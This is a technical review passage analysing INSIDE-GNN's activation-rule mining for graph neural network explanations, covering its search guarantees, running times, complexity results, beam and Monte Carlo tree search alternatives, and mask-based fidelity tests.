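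The bound is looser than it needs to be. For each node, it counts the information of every available unit, including units that are inactive at that node. In the four-unit example, no input can contribute more than two bits, and counting only active units would halve the starting bound from 20 to 10. The search could also start with a best score of 10, INSIDE-GNN's cutoff, instead of zero.

### Gaps in the guarantee

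An exhaustive search should return the best rule, but the closure step as described can prevent this in two ways.

First, closure can lower a rule's score. Suppose a rule has one unit, whose probability is 0.5 at every supporting node, so the rule provides one bit of information per graph. A second unit, whose probability is 0.95, is active at the same nodes. Closure adds it because the support stays the same. The information rises to 1.07 bits per graph, but the description length rises from 1.6 to 2.2, so the score per graph falls from 0.63 to 0.49. The search never scores the shorter rule, so at best it finds the highest-scoring closed rule.

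The second problem arises because support counts graphs instead of nodes. Suppose every graph in the target class has one node with h1 and h2 active and another with h1 and h3 active. Every graph in the other class also has a node with h1 and h2 active, but none has a node with h1 and h3 active. The pair h1 and h3 then separates the classes perfectly. But closure adds h1 to the empty rule, then h2, since neither changes the set of supporting graphs. Every later rule contains both h1 and h2, so the search never reaches the rule with only h1 and h3. Closure would avoid this if it added a unit only when that unit is active at every node that activates the rule. The software may well do so, but the paper defines the step in terms of graphs.

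The bound has a similar problem when information comes only from activating nodes, as in Kamal and colleagues' formula. Suppose a graph in the other class has one node where only h1 is active, with a probability of 0.1, and another where h1 and h2 are both active, with probabilities of 0.8 each. The rule "h1 and h2" gets 0.64 bits from this graph. But while h1 is chosen and h2 is still available, Kamal and colleagues' bound counts 3.32 bits, from the node where only h1 is active. It therefore subtracts too much and could cut off the best rule. The second term should use only nodes where all of A ∪ P is active. The journal paper's bound is safe for its printed formula, which takes the maximum over all of a graph's nodes.

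### Running times

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues wrote INSIDE-GNN in Python and ran it on an eight-core machine with 126 GB of memory. The table lists their six datasets by total number of nodes, calculated from the average graph sizes.

| Dataset | Graphs | Nodes | Rules found | Time (s) | Seconds per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| Aids | 2,000 | 31,400 | 60 | 5,160 | 86 |
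| BBBP | 1,640 | 39,500 | 60 | 6,000 | 100 |
| Proteins | 1,113 | 43,400 | 29 | 8,220 | 283 |
| Mutagen | 4,337 | 131,500 | 60 | 41,940 | 699 |
| DD | 1,168 | 313,000 | 47 | 212,400 | 4,519 |

Running times range from three minutes to 59 hours and rise with the number of nodes rather than the number of graphs. Mutagen has almost four times as many graphs as DD, but its search took a fifth of the time. Time also grows faster than the number of nodes. DD has ten times as many nodes as Aids, and its search took 41 times as long even though it found fewer rules. Weaker pruning on large graphs would explain this, but each dataset has its own network, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

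BA2 has only a fifth fewer nodes than Aids, but its search took 1/29 of the time, partly because it found a third as many rules. BA2's nodes also have no labels, so nodes in similar surroundings probably activate the same units, which leaves fewer distinct combinations to search.

The implementation probably matters as much as the size of the search. If each column of the DD table is stored as bits, with 64 rows to a machine word, finding the activating nodes of all 1,048,576 conjunctions takes about five billion word operations, which compiled code could do in seconds. Scoring the rules would add to this, but a search over 20 units can still take far less than 75 minutes per rule.

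Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues conclude that the times show "only the feasibility of the proposed method, not its practical application". They recommend giving up completeness in favor of heuristic searches. Kamal and colleagues later reported longer times for the exhaustive search on all four datasets they used.

INSIDE-GNN mines its rules only once per network. After that, it takes 8 to 84 ms on average to explain one prediction. GNNExplainer, which learns a separate mask for each graph, takes 80 to 240 ms, and PGM-Explainer, which builds a probabilistic model of the prediction, takes about 5 s. PGExplainer, which trains a model to generate masks, is slightly faster than INSIDE-GNN, at 6 to 20 ms.

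The number of explanations INSIDE-GNN must produce to make up for its mining time depends on the alternative. Compared with PGM-Explainer, it would need about 1,000 on Aids and about 43,000 on DD, which has only 1,168 graphs. Compared with GNNExplainer, it would need at least 22,000 even on Aids. Retraining the network would also mean mining the rules again.

### How hard the problem is in general

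Even a slow search over 20 units finishes eventually, but complexity results describe how the running time grows with the size of the table. *Computational Complexity of Three Central Problems in Itemset Mining* (Bessiere, Belaid and Lazaar, 2020) proves that deciding whether any rule with a given conclusion reaches a given confidence is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide this for every table in time polynomial in the table's size. When the columns are hidden units and the conclusion is an output class, this is the problem of deciding whether a sufficiently confident activation rule exists.

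The proof turns a logical formula into a table with two columns for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false". A rule reaches 50% confidence only if it includes exactly one column from each pair and those choices satisfy the formula. A fast method for finding confident rules would therefore also solve such formulas quickly, and solving them is a standard hard problem.

The difficulty comes from allowing exceptions. Checking whether a rule with 100% confidence exists is easy. The longest condition a row satisfies consists of all its active units, so the check tests, for each row in the class, whether any row outside the class also satisfies that condition. If one does, it is also a counterexample to every shorter condition the row satisfies.

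Learning theory has the same divide. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) recount in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* that conjunctions can be learned efficiently when one of them fits all the examples. When none does, finding the conjunction that classifies the most examples correctly is NP-hard, as Angluin and Laird showed for conjunctions without negation. Approximation is also hard, because it is NP-hard to distinguish a table where some conjunction is right on 99% of the examples from one where no conjunction is right on more than 51%. That result is for conjunctions that may include negated variables, but it also holds for conjunctions without negation, since adding a negated copy of every column turns negated variables into ordinary ones.

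For two classes of equal size, weighted relative accuracy is half the amount by which a rule's accuracy exceeds 50%, so these results apply to it. They don't cover INSIDE-GNN's contrastive score, which also depends on a background model. But like weighted relative accuracy, that score rises with support in one class and falls with support in the other, so a fast exact method seems unlikely.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, give the fastest known algorithm for predicting almost as well as the best conjunction. With n variables, it runs in time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The previous best was 2^Õ(n^(1/2)). For 512 units, n^(1/3) is 8. However, the algorithm's output need not be a conjunction, so it may not give a set of units that explains the network.

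Another approach is to list the frequent sets first and then look for good rules among them. The shortest useful list contains only the maximal sets, which are frequent sets that fall below the minimum support if any unit is added. *Reductions for Frequency-Based Data Mining Problems* (Neumann and Miettinen, 2017) cites Yang's proof that counting the maximal sets is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. It also cites a proof by Boros and colleagues that, given some of the maximal sets, deciding whether any are missing is NP-complete. *Space Lower Bounds for Itemset Frequency Sketches* (2014) adds that finding even one frequent set of nearly the largest size is NP-hard.

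Closed frequent sets are easier to list than maximal ones. *The Complexity of Maximal and Closed Frequent Tree Mining on Bounded Height Trees* (Komoto, Kurita and Ono, 2026) compares the closed and maximal versions of the problem for sets, sequences and graphs. For five of these six problems, no algorithm can run in time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output unless P = NP. The exception is listing closed frequent sets. Bessiere and colleagues describe existing miners for this task, such as LCM, as extremely efficient.

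The list can still be very long. Suppose that for each of 20 units there is a node where that unit is off and the other 19 are on. Those 20 nodes make every conjunction closed except the one containing all 20 units, which none of them satisfies, so closure merges nothing. A minimum support would remove many of these conjunctions, but INSIDE-GNN has no such threshold and relies on its loose bound instead.

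### Wider layers

The networks in these experiments have only 20 units per layer, while layers with 512 or 4,096 units are common in image and language networks. The table shows the total number of conjunctions and the number with exactly three, five or ten units.

| Units | All conjunctions | Three units | Five units | Ten units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,140 | 15,504 | 184,756 |
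| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 41,664 | 7.6 million | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10^154 | 22 million | 2.9 × 10^11 | 3.1 × 10^20 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 × 10^1233 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 9.6 × 10^15 | 3.6 × 10^29 |

Checking every conjunction over 64 units would take 585 years at a billion conjunctions per second. If the running time doubled with each added unit, the three-minute run for BA2 would take about 100 million years at 64 units.

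Pruning should slow this growth, but it would have to be extremely effective. If each extra unit added only 20% to the running time, BA2 would take about six days with 64 units per layer. With 512, it would take about 10^41 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The bound also gets looser as layers get wider, because the longest description grows while the shortest stays at 1. At the start of the search, the ratio of longest to shortest is 13 for 20 units, 39 for 64, 308 for 512 and 2,459 for 4,096.

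Limiting rules to a few units makes the number of conjunctions manageable. A search could check all three-unit conjunctions from 512 units in a reasonable time, and perhaps all those from 4,096. But the two most discriminative rules that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found on BA2, one for each class, have six and ten units. A layer of 512 units has 3.1 × 10^20 ten-unit conjunctions, about 17 times the number of conjunctions of any length from 64 units.

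## Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search on the same rules

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search examine only some of the possible conjunctions, so they can finish when an exhaustive search can't, but may miss the best rule. Kamal and colleagues tried both in place of INSIDE-GNN's exhaustive search. They kept the contrastive score, the update of the background model after each rule, the limit of ten rules per layer and class, and the cutoff of 10. Their networks again had three layers of 20 units, and they used four of the six datasets: Aids, BBBP, Mutagen and BA2.

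### Beam search

A beam search builds rules one unit at a time. It first scores every one-unit rule and keeps the best few. At each later level, it adds each remaining unit to each rule it kept, scores the results and again keeps the best few. It stops at a maximum depth and returns the highest-scoring rule from any level. The number of rules it keeps at each level is the width. Kamal and colleagues used a width of 20 and a maximum depth of 9.

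The following invented table has ten inputs, each treated as a graph with one node.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | h5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 7, 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |

Every input activates two units and every unit is active on four inputs, so the background model gives each cell a 0.4 probability of being active. Each active cell in a rule is therefore worth 1.32 bits. The best rule for class A is "h1 and h2", which scores 2.40 and holds on two inputs of class A and none of class B.

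A beam search of width 1 misses the pair h1 and h2. At the first level it keeps h3, which scores 1.65, while h1, h2 and h4 score 0 because each is active on two inputs of each class. The best extensions of h3 score 1.20 at the second level, and every rule scores 0 at the third because no input has three active units, so the search returns h3. With a width of 2, the beam also keeps one of the three units that score 0, and the search finds the pair only if that unit is h1 or h2. With a width of 3, the beam keeps at least one of h1 and h2, so the search finds the pair.

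A beam of width 20 over 20 units can't miss a pair, because it keeps every single unit at the first level and then scores all 190 pairs. It can miss a triple if none of the three pairs inside it ranks among the best 20. It reaches a longer rule only if the rule can be built one unit at a time from subsets that each survive at their level. The depth limit of nine units also excludes some rules outright, including one of the two most discriminative BA2 rules that Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report, which has ten units.

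The beam can also fill up with near-copies. If two units are active at almost the same nodes, swapping one for the other in a good rule gives a second rule that scores about as well, and both take up places in the beam. *Non-redundant Subgroup Discovery in Large and Complex Data* warns that keeping only the top scorers therefore limits exploration and can lower the quality of the final result, and it tests ways to make the beam more diverse. INSIDE-GNN updates its background model only between searches, so the update doesn't stop near-copies from filling the beam during a search.

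Another remedy is to repair the rule after the search. A beam search fixes its conditions one after another, so the numerical thresholds in the finished rule may not suit each other. *Optimizing SubDisc Subgroup Quality* (Van der Steeg, 2026), a thesis that starts from this problem, tests four methods for adjusting the thresholds afterwards. For activation rules with fixed thresholds, the equivalent would be to swap or drop single units. That would not recover the lost pair in the example, because h3 shares no unit with the pair.

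### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search comes from programs that play games such as Go. *Anytime discovery of a diverse set of patterns with Monte Carlo tree search* (Bosc, Boulicaut and colleagues, 2017) adapts it to data mining by treating the search as a one-player game in which each move adds a condition to a pattern. The program plays many games, partly at random, and more often repeats opening moves that have led to good patterns.

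In Kamal and colleagues' version, each node of the tree is a partial rule. Some units are decided and the rest are free. A decided unit is either required to be active or "loose", which means that the rule ignores it. An optional third state requires the unit to be inactive. The search for one rule repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, where every unit is free, the search moves to the child with the highest priority, then to that node's best child, until it reaches a node it has not yet tried. It skips any child whose upper bound is below the best score so far.
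2. **Random completion.** It decides the remaining free units at random and scores the resulting rule.
3. **Propagation.** It adds that score to a running total at every node on the path.
4. **Expansion.** It creates the node's children, one for each free unit and each state that unit can take.

The priority of a child is

v1 + v2 / visits + κ √(n × ln(parent's visits) / visits)

Here v1 is the score of the partial rule if all its free units are loose, v2 is the total score of the random completions that passed through the child, and n is the number of decided units. The last term is large for rarely visited children, so the search regularly returns to them. An unvisited child has infinite priority. Kamal and colleagues set κ to 100.

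In the same ten-input table, this can recover the pair that the narrow beam dropped. Suppose κ = 2 and the root has had 20 visits. The child "h3 active" has had nine of them. Its own score is 1.65 and its completions average 0.32, so its priority is 1.65 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 3.12. The child "h1 active" has had one visit, with a completion that scored 0. Its priority is 0 + 0 + 3.46 = 3.46, so the search visits it next despite its poor scores.

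The search has already tried this node, so it moves on to one of the node's children, such as "h1 and h2 active". It decides h3, h4 and h5 at random, with a one in eight chance that all three are loose. If they are, the completed rule scores 2.40, the best so far. Propagation then raises the average for "h1 active" from 0 to 1.20 and its priority to 3.67, so the search soon returns there. If one of the three units had been active, the completed rule would have scored 0. Even then, the partial rule's own score, v1, is already 2.40, which would also make the search return.

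### Where this tree search differs from others

The constant κ sets the balance between returning to good branches and trying neglected ones, and the right value depends on the size of the scores. If branches score in the hundreds, as some BA2 rules do, a κ of 100 has little influence on the choice between them once each has been visited many times. It dominates the choice when scores are close to the cutoff of 10. Bosc and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the scores in the standard selection formula to between 0 and 1.

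The average score of the completions is also unreliable when good rules are rare. If each free unit has an even chance of being active, a completion from near the root has about ten active units, and a random set of ten units may hold on very few graphs. A branch that contains one excellent rule can then have an average close to zero. Bosc and colleagues found that propagating the maximum up the tree worked better than propagating the average on most of their datasets, although the average did better on one with many good patterns. Their search also adds conditions gradually along each random path, stops before support becomes too low, and keeps the best pattern found on the path. Kamal and colleagues score only the end of the path, though v1 partly makes up for this.

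The third difference is how the searches handle duplicates. Tree search can decide units in any order, so it can reach a partial rule with five decided units in 120 ways. Each order creates a separate node with its own visit count and average, unless the program merges them. Bosc and colleagues merged them with a lookup table and obtained better patterns than by forcing a single order. Kamal and colleagues don't describe any merging.

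### How much work each search does

Beam search considers at most 20 × 40 × 9 = 7,200 candidates per rule, because it extends each of 20 kept rules with 40 possible conditions (each of 20 units active or inactive) at nine levels. The limit falls to 2,500 if rules can require only active units and no unit can appear twice. An exhaustive search over active units alone has to check or rule out about a million conjunctions (2^20), or about 3.5 billion (3^20) if rules can also require units to be inactive.

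The tree search has a limit of 100,000 iterations per rule, each with one random completion. That is a tenth of the number of conjunctions, but an iteration takes more work than scoring a conjunction. With 18 units still free, expansion creates 36 children, half of which add an active unit and so need a new score and upper bound. If the program calculates these when it creates the children, it scores well over a million partial rules in 100,000 iterations, more than the total number of conjunctions. Many of these are duplicates reached in a different order.

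The timings are consistent with this. If both searches found the full 60 rules on Mutagen, the exhaustive search took the equivalent of 4 ms per conjunction, counting those it skipped, and the tree search took at least 21 ms per iteration. The tree search considered 90% fewer candidates but cut the time only by half.

A search may run for fewer than 100,000 iterations, because Kamal and colleagues also stop it when any node has had more than 500 visits. Every iteration after the first passes through one of the root's 40 children, so after about 20,000 iterations at least one child must have passed 500 visits. Taken literally, this condition always ends the search before the limit of 100,000, and after only 501 iterations if the root itself counts. Kamal and colleagues may have meant the condition to apply only to complete rules.

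### Running times

The table gives the running times in hours and minutes, with Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' times for the exhaustive search in the last column.

| Dataset | Tree search | Exhaustive search | Exhaustive search, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aids | 14:24 | 11:14 | 1:26 |
| BBBP | 5:15 | 13:29 | 1:40 |
| Mutagen | 35:10 | 69:16 | 11:39 |
| BA2 | 0:37 | 2:22 | 0:03 |

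Kamal and colleagues report that beam search always took less than 20 minutes. On Mutagen, that makes it at least 200 times faster than their exhaustive search and 100 times faster than the tree search.

The tree search was two to four times faster than the exhaustive search on three datasets and slower on Aids. Kamal and colleagues attribute the delay on Aids to the last layer but don't explain why that layer was slow. They add that the tree search on Aids ended early because it ran over time, so the 14:24 recorded for it may not cover a full set of rules.

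The two sets of times for exhaustive search are hard to reconcile. Kamal and colleagues' figures are about 6 times as high on Mutagen, 8 times on Aids and BBBP, and 47 times on BA2. Yet both groups used Python, the same model of processor, nearly equal memory (128 GB and 126 GB), and the same network sizes and limits on the number of rules. A misprinted unit wouldn't explain the gap either, because if Kamal and colleagues' figures were in minutes and seconds, their search would be about ten times faster than the other group's on Mutagen but only slightly faster on BA2.

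The closure step, which skips branches that repeat earlier ones, most likely explains the discrepancy. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' algorithm includes it, while Kamal and colleagues describe a search that prunes only with the upper bound. In the previous section's four-unit example, leaving out closure raises the number of calls from 19 to 25. Closure should save the most calls where many units are active on the same graphs, which is probably the case for BA2 because its nodes are unlabelled. BA2 also has by far the largest gap. Differences between the trained networks could also contribute. Neither paper discusses the discrepancy, but timing the search with and without closure on the same network would settle the question.

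Whether tree search is faster than exhaustive search depends on the baseline. Compared with Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' times for exhaustive search, tree search is slower on all four datasets. It takes 3 times as long on Mutagen and BBBP, 10 times as long on Aids and 12 times as long on BA2. Beam search is still at least four times faster than exhaustive search on the three molecular datasets. On BA2, exhaustive search took three minutes, so the 20-minute limit for beam search doesn't show which was faster.

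### Total scores, and why the best rule can come too early

To compare quality, Kamal and colleagues added up the contrastive scores of the rules each search found. Exhaustive search had the highest total on the three molecular datasets, and tree search beat beam search, even on Aids, where it stopped early. Beam search is therefore faster but finds worse rules, at least by the score INSIDE-GNN itself uses.

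On BA2, the tree search beat the exhaustive search. In the last layer, for the class with five-node rings, the first two rules from the exhaustive search scored 700 and 261, a total of 961. The first two from the tree search scored 674 and 433, a total of 1,107. An approximate search can't find a better first rule than a correct exact search can. The tree search's first rule scored 4% lower, but it left more for the second rule.

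This can happen because each rule changes the background model. Suppose every active cell is worth one bit and none of the rules holds in the other class. Units h1 and h2 are active together on ten graphs. Units h1 and h3 are active together on nine graphs, six of which are among those ten. Units h2 and h4 are also active together on nine graphs, six of which are among the same ten. The two groups of nine share only two graphs.

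The best first rule is "h1 and h2", with 20 bits and a score of 9.1. After the update, the cells of h1 and h2 on those ten graphs carry no information. The best remaining rule is either h3 alone or h4 alone, with a score of 5.6, which brings the total to 14.7. If the search had started with "h1 and h3", which scores only 8.2, "h2 and h4" would have kept its full score of 8.2 because the two rules share no cells, and the total would have been 16.4.

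An exhaustive search for each rule therefore doesn't give the best set of ten rules. A search over whole sets would have to consider far more possibilities, since 2^20 conjunctions form about 5.5 × 10^11 pairs before any limit on overlap. In *Discovering Skylines of Subgroup Sets*, Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen search over sets of a fixed size for those in which neither quality nor diversity can improve without harming the other. They give an exact algorithm and a faster level-by-level heuristic. The tree search of Kamal and colleagues is not designed to find such sets, so its better total on BA2 was luck.

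### Rules that require inactive units

Kamal and colleagues also let the two heuristics require units to be inactive, so a rule can include the fact that the network did not detect something. The printed formula for information content covers only active units. It would naturally extend to inactive cells by giving each one −log2(1 − p) bits, where p is the probability that the unit is active. Inactivity would then be very informative for units that are nearly always active. At p = 0.95, an inactive cell would carry 4.3 bits and an active one 0.07.

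The larger space contains every rule that uses only active units, so an exact search could never find a worse first rule there. But the heuristics often did worse overall. Kamal and colleagues report higher totals only on BA2, where the result exceeded even the exhaustive search's, and on Aids, where it exceeded the other heuristics' but not the exhaustive search's. The tree search did not finish on Mutagen. The larger space has about 3,300 times as many rules, but the beam width and the number of iterations stayed the same. Random completions also become harder to satisfy, because with three equally likely states, a completion from the root sets conditions on about 13 units instead of ten. Kamal and colleagues conclude that their experiments don't settle whether inactive units are worth including.

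### High removal scores from large masks

A high contrastive score doesn't guarantee a good explanation, so Kamal and colleagues also applied the removal and keep tests. They built each mask from the nodes that activate a rule and their neighbours. The table shows the removal score, the keep score and the share of the graph inside the mask, for rules with only active units.

| Dataset | Exhaustive search | Tree search | Beam search |
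|---|---|---|---|
| Aids | 0.179 / 0.767 / 12% | 0.178 / 0.767 / 12% | 0.792 / 0.074 / 73% |
| BBBP | 0.312 / 0.420 / 8% | 0.624 / 0.131 / 74% | 0.522 / 0.170 / 55% |
| Mutagen | 0.499 / 0.305 / 4% | 0.526 / 0.344 / 6% | 0.514 / 0.309 / 6% |
| BA2 | 0.343 / 0.003 / 97% | 0.343 / 0.004 / 96% | 0.343 / 0.002 / 97% |

On Aids, beam search seems to do far better than the other two on both tests, but its masks cover 73% of the graph. Removing them leaves about four of the 16 atoms in an average molecule. The keep test on the exhaustive search's masks also leaves only a small fragment, and it changes the prediction by almost as much (0.767, compared with 0.792 when beam search's masks are removed). The network seems to change its output whenever it receives only a small piece of a molecule, whichever piece it is.

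Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' results on Aids support the same conclusion. Keeping only the mask changed the predicted class for 80.6% of molecules with each of the five kinds of INSIDE-GNN mask, a gradient-based method's masks, and PGM-Explainer's masks. About 80% of the molecules are in the positive class, so the network probably assigns nearly any small fragment to the negative one. The beam's removal score would then depend more on the size of its masks than on which atoms its rules pick out. A comparison with random masks of the same size would have tested this.

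Kamal and colleagues attribute the large masks to rules that hold at too many nodes. Adding the neighbours of those nodes makes the masks larger still. An atom in Aids has about two neighbours on average, so a rule that holds at a third of the atoms can mark nearly the whole molecule. The way masks are chosen may also contribute to their size. For each graph, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues take the rule whose mask has the highest removal score. If Kamal and colleagues did the same, a single rule that holds at many nodes would be enough to produce large masks across the graphs.

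The tree search's good results on BBBP have the same weakness. On BA2, all three searches mark nearly the entire graph, so the results can't show which search is better. Only Mutagen allows a fair comparison, because all the masks there are small. The three removal scores are within 0.03 of each other and the keep scores within 0.04, although the heuristics' masks are about 60% larger. Beam search took less than 20 minutes there to find rules that explained the predictions about as well as those from a search that took almost three days.

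### What the heuristics guarantee

Beam search at a given width is not guaranteed to find the best rule, or to come within any fixed distance of it, however long it runs. It would become exhaustive if the beam were wide enough to keep every partial rule. According to Bosc and colleagues, Monte Carlo tree search can return an answer at any time, improves that answer the longer it runs, and becomes exhaustive given enough time and memory.

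That guarantee has little practical value in Kamal and colleagues' setting. Unless the search merges duplicates, the complete tree over 20 units has 20! × 2^20, or about 2.6 × 10^24, endpoints for about a million different rules. The upper bound would remove some of these endpoints, but an exhaustive search of the rules would still finish long before the tree search. With a limit of 100,000 iterations, the tree search is a heuristic, like beam search.

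Bosc and colleagues found stronger evidence for tree search on larger problems. They hid five patterns in each of several artificial datasets and measured how completely each method recovered them within five minutes. On the largest dataset, which had 20,000 rows and 50 attributes with 200 possible values each, tree search recovered all five patterns within 5,000 iterations, while neither beam search nor an established exhaustive method finished in time. On three smaller datasets, beams of width 10 or 100 also recovered the patterns almost perfectly. On real data, beam search usually returned more redundant and less diverse patterns, but it was faster. On tic-tac-toe positions, even a beam of width 500 took less time than 100,000 iterations of tree search.

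These tests differ from activation-rule mining in two ways. First, Bosc and colleagues wanted many different patterns from one search, whereas INSIDE-GNN takes only the best rule from each search. A lack of diversity in the beam's final list therefore matters less for INSIDE-GNN, though it can still make the search miss the best rule. Second, Bosc and colleagues limited patterns to five conditions in their tests on real data. *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) notes a lack of systematic comparisons of search methods under different limits on the number of conditions. Kamal and colleagues report only one beam width and one depth, so their results don't show how much a wider or deeper beam would improve the rules.

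In Bosc and colleagues' experiments, the dataset most like a wide hidden layer is Bibtex, which has 7,395 rows and 1,836 binary columns. Tree search completed 100,000 iterations on it in four minutes, but beam search reached the five-minute limit before finishing because it had to score the whole first level before going deeper.

With Kamal and colleagues' beam settings, the number of candidates grows only linearly with the number of units, from about 82,000 per rule for 512 units to about 660,000 for 4,096. If the Mutagen run used the full 20 minutes for 60 rules, each candidate took about 8 ms. At that speed, a rule over 512 units would take 11 minutes. But the beam would keep only 20 of the 512 single units, so it could miss even a two-unit rule by discarding both units at the first level.

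On a wider layer, tree search has to spread the same number of iterations over more branches. Bosc and colleagues list this as one of its main limits, because the basic method tries every child of a node once before returning to any of them. With 4,096 units the root has 8,192 children, so 100,000 iterations allow an average of 12 visits to each. Memory use also grows with the number of iterations, because the program has to store the tree. Kamal and colleagues tested both searches only on layers of at most 20 units, where their exhaustive search could still finish and a heuristic was least necessary.

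## What the INSIDE-GNN rules explain: mask tests and translation into subgraphs

Searching for high-scoring rules is worth the computation only if the rules explain the network. To test this, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tried to rebuild each network's outputs from its rules, turned the rules into masks, and translated them into node descriptions and small graphs that a reader can recognise. The experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and most of the competing methods they include date from 2019 and 2020.

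### Rebuilding the network's output

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues described each graph by how many of its nodes activate each rule. They trained a decision tree, which is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, to predict the network's output from these counts alone. Its predictions matched the network's output on 86% to 98% of test graphs.

These figures need a baseline, because always guessing the network's more common output would also often match its predictions. The removal results give the size of each output class, since the paper reports the share of predictions that flip in each class and overall. On DD, for example, one kind of mask flips the prediction for 48.9% of negative graphs, all positive graphs and 66.3% of all graphs, so the network must assign about 34% of graphs to the positive class. The last column of the table shows how many of the baseline's errors the tree avoids.

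| Dataset | Tree agrees with network | Network's more common output | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 98% | 51% | 96% |
| Aids | 96% | 81% | 79% |
| Mutagen | 87% | 61% | 67% |
| Proteins | 87% | 65% | 63% |
| DD | 86% | 66% | 59% |
| BBBP | 89% | 81% | 42% |

BBBP has the third-highest agreement but the weakest result, since guessing "positive" every time would already match the network on 81% of molecules.

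The rules carry a lot of information about the output, but the tree doesn't use them as they are written. A graph satisfies a rule if just one of its nodes activates it, whereas the tree can test whether more than, say, four nodes do. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also don't compare their tree with one given counts for single units or for random groups of units, so the result doesn't show that mining the conjunctions was necessary. They acknowledge that the tree isn't an interpretable model, because its tests refer to groups of hidden units.

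### Four ways to build a mask

To explain a single prediction, INSIDE-GNN takes a rule that the graph activates and marks part of the graph as responsible. There are four policies:

- A node mask contains the activating nodes and the edges attached to them.
- An ego mask contains everything within ℓ edges of an activating node, where ℓ is the rule's layer.
- A decay mask gives each edge a weight that falls with distance from the activating nodes.
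- A top-k mask keeps only the k edges with the highest decay weights, with k set to 5 or 10.

In the decay mask, an activating node contributes 1/2 to its own weight, 1/4 to each neighbour's, 1/8 to that of each node two edges away, and so on up to ℓ edges. An edge's weight is the sum of the weights at its two ends. Suppose a rule from layer 2 holds only at the first atom in a chain of four. The atoms then have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 0, so the three edges have weights 3/4, 3/8 and 1/8.

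### Scores on the two tests

The table compares INSIDE-GNN with GNNExplainer, first using their ordinary masks and then using five-edge masks. Each cell gives the removal score (higher is better) and then the keep score (lower is better), both based on predicted probability.

| Dataset | INSIDE-GNN, node masks | GNNExplainer | INSIDE-GNN, five edges | GNNExplainer, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
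| DD | 0.490 / 0.133 | 0.077 / 0.075 | 0.276 / 0.341 | 0.020 / 0.348 |
| Proteins | 0.359 / 0.160 | 0.021 / 0.021 | 0.069 / 0.287 | 0.026 / 0.228 |
| BA2 | 0.342 / 0.000 | 0.093 / 0.223 | 0.353 / 0.323 | 0.183 / 0.321 |
| Aids | 0.175 / 0.767 | 0.036 / 0.036 | 0.160 / 0.770 | 0.060 / 0.101 |
| BBBP | 0.362 / 0.374 | 0.100 / 0.099 | 0.271 / 0.441 | 0.086 / 0.216 |
| Mutagen | 0.582 / 0.237 | 0.177 / 0.140 | 0.450 / 0.341 | 0.226 / 0.297 |

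Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that INSIDE-GNN's average gain over the best rival on the removal test is 231% by probability and 207% by flipped predictions. These figures are probably ratios rather than increases. With the best INSIDE-GNN mask and the best rival chosen for each dataset, INSIDE-GNN's published scores average 2.2 times the rival's by probability and 2.3 times by flipped predictions, which are increases of 120% and 130%.

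Comparing five-edge masks is fairer because the masks are all the same size. INSIDE-GNN still has the highest removal score on all six datasets, 1.6 to 3.5 times the best score among GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the gradient-based method.

On the keep test, GNNExplainer's ordinary masks do better on every dataset except BA2, but this is limited evidence that they find the important parts of the graph. GNNExplainer assigns continuous weights, and on five of the datasets its masks have a sparsity of about 0.5. On four of those five, its keep score is almost identical to its removal score, so the network's output changes about as little when it is given only the mask as when it is given the graph without it. The low keep score therefore doesn't show that the mask found the important half. When each method's mask has five edges, the two are about equal on DD and BA2, and GNNExplainer does better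 on the other four datasets, by a wide margin on Aids.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues attribute INSIDE-GNN's weakness on the keep test to building each mask from a single rule, and suggest combining rules. No rule separates the classes completely, and they note that the rules for Mutagen and BBBP are less discriminative than the others.

The competing methods' scores also vary between publications. PGM-Explainer's removal score on Mutagen is 0.260 in the INSIDE-GNN paper but 0.123 in Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' later article, although INSIDE-GNN's score is 0.582 in both.

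### Picking the best mask after the test

INSIDE-GNN picks the rule with the highest removal score for each graph, so its reported score is the best of up to 60 attempts, while each competing method is scored on one mask. Suppose a method produced 20 masks per graph at random, with removal scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. A single mask would average 0.20, but the best of the 20 would average 0.38, so selection alone could produce much of a twofold lead.

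Choosing a mask this way is legitimate if the goal is to pass the removal test, since the network is available to run. But the method then optimises the removal score, so the score is no longer an independent check on it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues criticise rival methods for building masks by querying the network with altered graphs, yet their own selection step does the same. Raj and Mileo later kept the practice in ActiMine-GNN, which chooses the best of several mask variants for each graph.

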